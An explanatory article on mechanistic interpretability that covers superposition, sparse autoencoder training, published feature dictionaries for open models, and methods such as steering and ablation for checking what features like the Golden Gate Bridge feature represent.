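# Finding concepts inside a large language model and tracing how they lead from prompt to output

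## How a language model processes a prompt, and why its concepts are hard to find

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the scores predict real text well, without anyone writing the model's rules by hand. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that researchers know the mathematics of the trained network exactly but do not know why it results in the behaviour they see.

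The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to close this gap. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Since 2023, some researchers in the field have trained a second, smaller network on a language model's internal activity. This second network splits the activity into thousands or millions of "features", many of which match concepts that people recognise. The researchers then study how the features lead from a prompt to an answer. They use this indirect method because of how a language model works.

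### From a prompt to the next token

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin".

Before the model runs, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training. An embedding has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

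Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers (GPT-3, a well-known model of 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention part and then an MLP, short for multilayer perceptron. Both parts work in the same manner: they take in the vector at a token position, compute something from it, and add the result back to it. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. At any depth in the model it is a plain sum:

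residual stream = token embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

Elhage and colleagues call the stream a "communication channel" because it does no processing of its own and layers can pass information on only through it. What one layer adds stays there for all later layers, unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative. Because the stream is a sum, anyone tracing a computation can split a vector late in the model into the contributions of the parts that produced it.

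Attention moves information between positions. Without it, the vector at the final "is" would depend only on that word, not on "Dallas". Each attention part contains several heads that run side by side. At a given position, a head computes one vector from the current position (the query) and one from each position up to and including it (the keys). It compares the query with each key by a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. It then turns these dot products into weights that sum to one and determine how much the head takes from each position. The head uses the weights to average a third set of vectors (the values), which carry the content, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. The matrices that determine what information the head moves are separate from those that determine the weights.

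The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and passes each number through a simple nonlinear function. For example, the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The entries of the resulting list are the model's neurons. The MLP then multiplies this list by a second matrix to get a vector of the stream's size, and adds that vector to the stream.

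After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

Without its layers, a model would pass the embedding straight to the unembedding and could learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The attention heads and the MLPs must therefore connect Dallas to Austin, and doing so must change the vectors between the embedding and the unembedding.

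### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron's activation is the number it has at a given token, and the activations of a whole layer at that token form an activation vector. Researchers also use this term for the vector in the residual stream. We can picture an activation vector as a point in a space with one axis for each number. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of the axes, such as two parts of the first to minus one part of the seventh. The dot product of the activation vector with a direction measures how much of that mixture the vector contains. In the simplest case, the direction runs along one axis and corresponds to a single neuron.

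An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and get a model that behaves identically although every number in the stream is different. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the 300th number in the stream to mean anything.

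The word "feature" is harder to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature might be any function of the input, but then an arbitrary blend of "cat" and "car" would be as much a feature as "cat". It might be any property that humans understand, but a model that predicts how proteins fold may well rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They tentatively settle on a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular. Later work mostly uses "feature" to mean one unit of a learned dictionary, with a direction and an activation strength. It is safer to use "concept" for something the model may represent and "feature" for a unit that dictionary training produces, because it takes evidence to show that a feature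 corresponds to a concept.

### Concepts as directions

The search for concepts inside a model usually starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. The standard illustration uses word vectors. In an example with invented numbers, "man" is (2, 1, 0), "woman" is (0, 1, 2) and "king" is (3, 4, 1). The step from "man" to "woman" is (−2, 0, 2), and adding it to "king" gives (1, 4, 3), which is the vector for "queen" in this example. Gender is then a direction, and so is royalty, the step (1, 3, 1) from "man" to "king". Both directions involve more than one coordinate, and the first coordinate changes with both gender and royalty.

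On this view, an activation vector is a weighted sum of concept directions, and each weight measures how strongly its concept is present. There is good reason to expect something like this, because a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the vector before it and so can pick out a direction in one step. Elhage and colleagues point out that a concept in a non-linear format would need further layers to unpack. The hypothesis concerns only the form in which a concept is stored, so working out from raw text that a passage is sarcastic may still take many non-linear steps.

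Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that even the word analogies are fragile. The GloVe word vectors of 2014 solved 75% of one set of analogies but fewer than 30% of a larger one. The survey separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept in a network is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, some language models appear to place the days of the week around a circle, which suits something that repeats but takes at least two dimensions rather than a single direction. The weak version has many supporting cases, but hardly any finding could refute it.

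Whether researchers find a concept also depends on how they define it. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers trained linear probes, which read out information using only weighted sums of activations, to tell black pieces from white ones, and the probes were right 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers instead trained probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. The information did lie along a direction, but that direction distinguished pieces by player rather than by color.

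### Polysemantic neurons

Few neurons in language models seem to correspond to a single concept, though some in image networks come close, such as those that detect curves. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an image network, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. One can't tell from such a neuron's activation alone which of these things is present, and an explanation of the model in terms of its neurons soon becomes unreadable.

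### The superposition hypothesis

The best-known explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model has more concepts to store than neurons, so it cannot give each concept its own neuron and may instead store concepts along overlapping directions. The hypothesis also applies to the residual stream, where space is even scarcer. If each layer has four neurons per stream dimension, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all their outputs must pass through the stream.

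A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles need only be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. These directions interfere with one another, so when one concept is present, a readout along a neighbouring direction also registers a little. The scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once. This is plausible for text, since hardly any passage concerns, for example, both Korean grammar and web servers.

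For example, five concepts can be represented in two dimensions as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, at strength 1, the dot products with the five arrows are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying a ReLU gives 0.69 for the first concept and zero for the others, so the readout identifies the right concept but understates its strength. If the first and third concepts are both active at strength 1, their dot products are only 0.19 each, while the dot product for the second concept, which is inactive, is 0.62. After the same subtraction and ReLU, only the inactive second concept has a nonzero reading.

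The harm from these mistakes depends on how often concepts are active together. If each of the five is active independently on one input in ten, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs. If each is active on one input in a hundred, that falls to about 0.1%, and the occasional mistake does little harm compared with leaving out three concepts.

Networks can learn this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model that compresses a list of artificial concept strengths *x* into a shorter vector *h* = *Wx* and is trained to recover the list as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where *W* is a learned matrix and *b* is a learned offset that serves as the subtraction above. With two dimensions and five concepts of unequal importance, every concept always present, the model kept the two most important concepts at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time,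 it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. The same model without the ReLU never stored more concepts than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The caution is fair, because the experimenters chose the toy model's concepts, whereas nobody has a list of the concepts in a language model.

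The number of dimensions needed to represent concepts depends on how they are read out as well as how they are stored. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a purely linear readout that works for every combination of active concepts needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of how many concepts are active at once. Methods that exploit sparsity can use fewer dimensions, roughly in proportion to the number of active concepts, up to a logarithmic factor. These methods belong to compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero.

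Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Concepts could lie at right angles but be rotated away from the neuron axes, so that every neuron would respond to several of them. The LessWrong essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives non-linear and compositional representations as other possible causes. Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron directly. Bricken and colleagues show this with a model that has one on-or-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. The model predicts better when the neuron responds to two situations than when it responds to one. If the neuron responds to one, the model gets that situation right but must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the model always guesses between two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or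 about 0.69.

Superposition nonetheless became the premise of the work that followed. If it holds, studying neurons one at a time is the wrong approach, but the concepts are still there as directions, and their rarity gives a handle for finding them. Bricken and colleagues write the activation vector **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a constant vector, each **d** is the direction of a feature and each *f* is its activation on the token at hand. The sum contains more features than **x** has dimensions, but nearly all the *f*s are zero on any one token. Dictionary learning is the search for such a set of directions, given only a large sample of activation vectors. In 2026 researchers disputed both the premise and the need for learned features that seemed to follow from it, with Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are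 Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, making a case for the model's own neurons.

### Two questions

Researchers have studied two questions about features, largely one after the other. In 2023 and 2024, they worked mainly on the first, which is what concepts are present in a model's activations. For the Dallas prompt, the question is whether anything in the vectors represents Texas, a word the prompt does not contain, or the idea of a capital city.

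Even a full list of the model's concepts would not show how it gets to "Austin". It might work out the state and then look up its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training text. A representation of Texas could be present in either case without contributing to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore argue that researchers need to know how the model's building blocks interact as well as what they are. Since 2025, research has focused mainly on how features act on one another, layer by layer, until one token's logit is the highest.

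## Training a dictionary of features

Researchers can collect a nearly unlimited number of activation vectors for dictionary learning by running the language model on text and saving the vectors at one point inside it. They then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these vectors. An SAE is a small network that takes in an activation vector, expresses it through a few active features out of a large set, and rebuilds the vector from them.

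Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the second network by training language models without superposition, even models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic, for the reason their one-neuron example illustrates. They concluded that the approach was not viable and left the language model as it was.

### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

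The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *c*ᵢ)

Here **x** is the activation vector, **e**ᵢ is a learned vector of the same length (one row of the encoder matrix), and *c*ᵢ is a learned number called the bias. If the bias is negative, the feature becomes active only when the dot product exceeds a threshold. This removes small readings caused by interference, as subtracting 0.31 did in the pentagon example.

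The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector:

**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

The constant vector **b** covers what all activation vectors have in common, so no feature has to be active on every token to supply it. The decoder has no nonlinear step, so each feature can add only a multiple of its own direction **d**ᵢ. The method therefore assumes the linear representation hypothesis. If a model places the days of the week around a circle, for example, the autoencoder has to approximate the circle with several separate features.

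A feature's encoder vector and decoder direction can differ. The decoder best rebuilds a concept's contribution using the concept's own direction, but the best encoder vector for detecting that concept may tilt away from neighbouring concepts that would otherwise interfere.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

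The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Minimizing this term alone would not ensure that the features are interpretable. An autoencoder with two features for every dimension of **x**, one pointing along the axis and one pointing the opposite way, could copy any vector perfectly, but its features would be no easier to interpret than the axes. The second term, the L1 penalty, adds λ to the loss for every unit of activation, so training favours descriptions that need few active features.

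Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active features, known as L0. But training uses gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. A small adjustment usually leaves the number of active features unchanged, so a penalty on L0 doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights. Researchers instead penalise the sum of the activations, which changes smoothly.

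An autoencoder could halve every activation and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the rebuilt vector. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by keeping every **d**ᵢ at length 1. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

The encoder is deliberately weak. Even when the directions are known, finding the sparsest combination that produces a given vector is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Some algorithms find good approximations by searching repeatedly. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these but chose an encoder that computes everything in one pass, partly because it can handle billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover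 concepts that the language model itself cannot access. A one-pass encoder resembles the model's own MLPs and should be about as powerful.

The loss does not depend on what the language model does with **x** afterwards. This is a weakness because a feature could reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses. But it also means that a feature's effect on the model's output is independent evidence about the feature.

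### Shrinkage and interference in a small example

Suppose a model stores three concepts along unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose also that the encoder vectors and the decoder directions both equal these unit vectors, every encoder bias is −0.5, and **b** is left out.

If concept 1 is present alone at strength 2, the dot product of its direction with the activation vector is 2, and the dot products for the other two concepts are −1 each. After the bias and the ReLU, the feature values are (1.5, 0, 0). Only the feature for concept 1 is active, which is correct, but the rebuilt vector has length 1.5 instead of 2, so the squared error is 0.25.

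The bias causes this error, since the vector would be reconstructed exactly if the bias were zero. But an L1 penalty produces such a bias. With λ = 1, the loss on this input is (2 − *f*)² + *f*. The correct activation of 2 gives a loss of 2, while an activation of 1.5 gives the lowest possible loss, 1.75. For any concept whose true strength is above λ/2, the loss is lowest when the activation is the true strength minus λ/2. The penalty is meant to keep unnecessary features at zero, but it also lowers the activations of features that should be active, an effect called shrinkage.

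Now let concepts 1 and 2 both be present at strength 2. Each contributes 2 to its own dot product and subtracts 1 from each of the other two, so the dot products are 1, 1 and −2. The feature activations are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the squared error is 2.25, nine times as large as before. Each active feature is 1.5 too low, with 0.5 due to shrinkage and 1 due to interference. Removing the bias would not remove the interference. A search over combinations of activations could find (2, 2, 0), which would rebuild the vector exactly, but the encoder computes each feature separately and does not correct for the other active concept.

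In a real model the directions are much closer to right angles, so any two concepts interfere far less than these do. But a dictionary may have hundreds of features active on one token, and many small errors can add up. Sparsity limits the total error and makes the result easier to read.

### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

In an autoencoder with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, the same mechanism determines which features are active and how strongly. Two newer designs largely separate these decisions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for Google DeepMind's open collection of dictionaries, describes both designs.

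A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no L1 penalty, which would shrink the remaining activations. TopK is also easier to tune because *k* sets the number of active features directly. With L1, researchers have to choose λ and train the autoencoder before they learn how many features are active on a typical token. The drawback of TopK is that it uses the same number of features for a comma as for a word whose meaning depends on a whole paragraph.

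A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. McDougall and colleagues penalise L0 directly. Because the jump provides no gradient for adjusting the threshold, they use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes a smooth approximation for the jump when computing that gradient. They replace the simple penalty with one that grows with the squared distance from a target L0, which makes the final sparsity predictable. They also penalise features that are active too often. An aggressive form of this penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

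Applied to the three concepts in the plane, with no bias in the newer designs, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Concept 1 alone | Squared error | Concepts 1 and 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias −0.5 | (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.25 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| TopK, *k* = 2 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| TopK, *k* = 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) | 3 |

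TopK and JumpReLU remove the shrinkage but not the interference. The last row also shows that when *k* is too small, the autoencoder drops a concept that is present.

McDougall and colleagues say JumpReLU trades off sparsity and accuracy slightly better than the alternatives. One of these researchers developed JumpReLU, and other groups still use TopK, so the choice between the two probably matters less than the move away from L1.

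None of the three rules prevents dead features, which stop being active on any input. Such a feature has no effect on the rebuilt vector, so training on the ordinary loss doesn't change it, and it stays dead. Bricken and colleagues checked for such features periodically and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly. A later remedy adds a second loss term that trains the dead features to predict the error left by the live ones.

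### Where to read, how many features, how sparse

An autoencoder can work on any vector in the model. Bricken and colleagues used the activations of the MLP's neurons because they wanted to decompose the MLP. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through their model. The stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract concepts. They also hoped to reduce cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one concept over the MLPs of several layers. A dictionary for a single MLP would capture only part of such a concept, but the residual stream adds the parts together. However, a feature in the stream does not indicate which layer produced it.

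McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries at three places in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. They measured each dictionary's fraction of variance unexplained, which is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average vector, and found it similar at all three places. But when they put the rebuilt vectors back into the language model, the residual stream dictionaries worsened its next-token predictions the most. That makes sense because an error in the stream affects everything that later layers receive, and one MLP's output is only one of the vectors added into the stream.

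More features give a more accurate reconstruction, with diminishing returns. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured two public dictionaries for layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. The one with about 32,000 features left 40% of the variance unexplained, and the one with about 128,000 left 33%. At a middle layer of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the same increase in size lowered the unexplained variance from 18% to 15%. In both cases, four times as many features removed only about a sixth of the unexplained variance.

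Sparsity is harder to choose. Changing λ changes the loss itself, so researchers cannot use the loss to compare runs with different penalties. More active features make the reconstruction more accurate, but a list of 300 features per token takes longer to read than a list of 30. McDougall and colleagues train versions of the same dictionary at several target values of L0, from 10 to 150, and let users choose.

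Researchers also usually rescale the training vectors, whose lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so that one setting of λ works for every layer. Within a layer, a few vectors may be far longer than the rest, often at the first token of a text, and a squared error gives them enormous weight. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen Team on dictionaries for its own models, describes leaving these long vectors out of training.

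### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

For the 2023 experiment, Bricken and colleagues used a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons in its MLP, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. It was about the simplest language model that nobody could explain. They reasoned that such a small model would have fewer concepts, so a dictionary that took little compute to train might cover them. The model's features also act on the logits almost linearly, which makes their effects easy to calculate.

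They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from this MLP. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron, and most of their analysis concerns one with 4,096. The features looked sharper to them with more training data, but they found no single number they could use to judge whether a run had succeeded. They tried measuring the total information in the features and the errors together, but by this measure runs with hundreds of active features per token sometimes scored better than much sparser ones. So they combined several checks, including reading through the features by hand and measuring how often each was active.

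It was unclear whether these methods would work on a model in everyday use until May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues published dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They used ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, in three sizes: 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. The paper came out again as a preprint in May 2026.

A badly planned run at this scale wastes a lot of computing power. The computing power needed for training grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so a fixed amount can train a large dictionary for a few steps or a small one for many. Templeton and colleagues trained many dictionaries to find the best balance for each amount of computing power. At that balance, the loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of computing power lowered it by about the same percentage. The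 best numbers of features and steps both grew with computing power, the number of features somewhat faster. Templeton and colleagues used these trends to set the length of the largest run and to choose learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment.

Such scaling laws predict only the loss that dictionary training will reach. Templeton and colleagues found that a low loss tended to accompany interpretable features when λ was sensible, and they used λ = 5 throughout. They had little confidence that this loss was the best measure, and thought that another λ or a different loss function might work better.

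In all three dictionaries, including the one with 34 million features, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is extremely sparse. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, but the unexplained part, up to about a third, may still be important to the model.

Dead features were the other large drawback. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features, so the largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features. The count of dead features may be slightly too high, since a feature for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would probably look dead in this sample.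 Templeton and colleagues still treated the dead features as a fault of the training procedure and expected later methods to reduce it.

There is some evidence that they were right. The Qwen Team used TopK and the extra loss term for dead features, and reports that almost all of its dictionaries have a negligible number of them. But the largest of these dictionaries has only 131,072 features, and dead features were also rare in Anthropic's smallest dictionary, which is eight times as large.

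### Open dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on it. They work with models whose weights anyone can download, and they often use dictionaries that others have trained, because training one for every layer takes a lot of computation. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, has 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. With 81,920 features per layer, the encoders and decoders for all layers contain about 54 billion numbers, twice as many as the model itself.

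The most extensive collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released on 19 December 2025 for Gemma 3, a family of open models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Building it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. It includes dictionaries for every layer of all five model sizes, in both the base and conversation-tuned versions. Four layers in each model have dictionaries in a wider range of sizes and sparsity levels. In the 4-billion-parameter model, these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, counting from zero. The autoencoders use JumpReLU and a loss that *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes as a Matryoshka loss, which applies to several nested dictionary sizes at once. The first few thousand features must therefore give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves, and later features add detail. The collection also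 includes transcoders, sparse networks that can replace an MLP.

Google has since released Gemma 4, but Gemma Scope 2 was still the current version on Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page in July 2026. Others have released dictionaries for some Gemma 4 models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website where anyone can look through features and the texts that activate them, hosts a dictionary by the group Decode Research for one layer of Gemma 4 E4B. *60 Layers of Interpretability*, by Adam Kruger, provides dictionaries for every layer of the 31-billion-parameter version. Kruger released these on his own and without peer review, so users should check the features before relying on them.

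The Qwen Team's collection covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. It omits the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, but Decode Research has a dictionary for one layer of that model, and *REINS-SAE*, a set of dictionaries that accompanies a paper on steering models towards refusal, also covers it.

| Model | Source | Residual stream layers | Features per dictionary |
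|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | McDougall and colleagues | All | 16,384 or 262,144; up to about 1 million at four layers |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Neuronpedia | Layer 21 | About 65,000 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Kruger | All 60 | 43,008 |
| Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B | *Qwen-Scope* | All | 32,768 to 131,072 |
| Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | *Qwen-Scope* | All | 32,768 to 131,072 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Neuronpedia | Layer 15 | About 65,000 |
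| Qwen3.5 4B (base) | *REINS-SAE* | All 32 | 20,480 |

Researchers still use older models because so much earlier work exists on them. Llama 3.1 8B has several public dictionaries. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released one of them along with a dictionary for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). As of October 2026, Neuronpedia also listed dictionaries for OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.

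The number of layers that need dictionaries depends on the question. A researcher needs a dictionary for only one layer to test whether the model represents Texas there when it processes the Dallas prompt. To trace Texas from the layer where it first appears to the layer where it affects the answer, the researcher needs dictionaries for all the layers in between.

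## Working out what a feature represents

Training a dictionary produces millions of features that are numbered but not named. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge, but researchers can't tell this from its encoder vector or decoder direction. They have to infer it from the texts that activate the feature and from how the model's output changes when they change the feature's value.

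A label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" is a hypothesis about what a feature represents, and it can be wrong in several ways. The feature may be active on texts that have nothing to do with the bridge (poor specificity) or inactive on texts about the bridge (poor sensitivity). It may also be active on exactly the texts about the bridge but have no effect on what the model writes. No single check catches all of these errors, so researchers use several.

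### Reading texts across the whole range

Researchers start by reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 texts for each feature. For feature 31,164,353, the published examples all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, including one in which a tourist hopes to reach it before sunset.

Reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly suggests a label quickly, but the label may fit only those texts. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you read only their top texts, and that the other meanings appear at weaker activations. They therefore divide the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sample texts from each.

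The label "Arabic script" can be checked exactly, because a program can recognise Arabic characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The label fits strong activations better than weak ones. The share is 98% where the activation is above 5 and 25% where the feature is barely active, though even 25% is nearly 200 times the share in the training tokens.

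A program that recognises references to a bridge is harder to write, so Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature on a scale from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the feature cleanly identified the highlighted text, and a 0 meant the label was irrelevant to the whole passage. Strong activations matched the label very well. Weaker ones matched it less well and included references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

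These weak activations are hard to interpret. The model might use a low value to represent low confidence or a loosely related idea. Weak activations could also come from interference or a flaw in the dictionary, or they might only look wrong because the feature's label is slightly off. Templeton and colleagues are not too worried about them, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This argument is strong in a one-layer model, where features act on the logits almost linearly, but Bricken and colleagues concede that it is not conclusive in larger models.

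To test sensitivity, researchers need texts about the concept that they did not find through the feature. The Arabic feature, for example, missed five occurrences of the prefix "al-" in a random sample, and a second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues used the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, though they had trained the dictionary only on text. These results rule out the possibility that the feature represents only the English words "Golden Gate Bridge", a narrower label that would have fitted the top texts just as well.

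### Promoted tokens and neighbours

To check quickly whether a feature affects the output, researchers can multiply its direction by the matrices between it and the logits, which gives a list of the tokens whose scores the feature raises most. For the Arabic feature, these were mostly Arabic characters and fragments of them. The method works best close to the output, because later layers can transform a feature's contribution. The bridge feature is in the middle of a much deeper model, and Templeton and colleagues tested its effects by steering.

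Researchers also compare a feature's direction with other features' directions, using cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1). The bridge feature's close neighbours include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a San Francisco park. Anthropic's public summary also lists the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, the Hitchcock film set in the city. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are less similar to the bridge feature, and those for tourist attractions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, are less similar still.

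Comparing a feature with its neighbours can show that its label is too broad. "San Francisco landmarks" would fit many of the texts that activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but Alcatraz has its own feature. A good label also has to distinguish the feature from others active on the same word. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features include one for the word "bridge" in any language, one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks.

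How narrow the label should be also depends on the size of the dictionary. Of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the smallest has one "San Francisco" feature, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. This pattern is called feature splitting.

### Steering

In steering, researchers hold a feature at a value they choose while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues first split the activation vector into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They change one feature's activation from *f* to a chosen value *v*, rebuild the vector, add the error back, and let the later layers continue. Everything else cancels, so the new vector is

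**x**′ = **x** + (*v* − *f*)**d**

where **d** is the feature's direction. They do this at every token.

The model normally replied that it had no physical form when asked about it. When researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded activation, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". According to Anthropic, the altered model mentioned the bridge in response to almost any query. This is good evidence for the label, because the researchers had chosen the label using only texts that activate the feature, and then tested it on prompts where the feature is normally inactive.

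When steering, Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature to values outside the range that occurs in real text. They suspect this is because a feature normally works alongside related features, while steering changes only one. At around 100 times its maximum in real text, the model typically produces nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. Steering therefore shows what a feature can do when it is unusually strong, which may differ from what it does at ordinary strength.

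Ablation, which sets an active feature to zero, tests the feature at the strength it has on a real prompt. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated each active feature in turn. The five with the largest effect on the answer "Sacramento" were features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th, so someone who read only the labels of the most active features would have missed both. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

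### A feature for errors in code

Abstract concepts are harder to label because many descriptions fit the same texts. One feature in the smallest dictionary was active on a Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". The feature might have represented Python errors, typos, or that particular misspelling.

Templeton and colleagues wrote new texts to distinguish between these possibilities. The feature was active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in ordinary English, so it did not detect typos in general. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, which are not spelling mistakes. They concluded that it represents many kinds of errors in code, though probably not all, since other features may cover other kinds.

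The steering results agree with this label. On correct code, setting the feature to three times its maximum activation made the model invent an error message. On the faulty code, setting it to minus five times its maximum made the model give the output that the code would have produced without the bug. When the prompt also included an extra prompt for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function correctly, though this result depended heavily on the exact wording.

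### Labelling by language model

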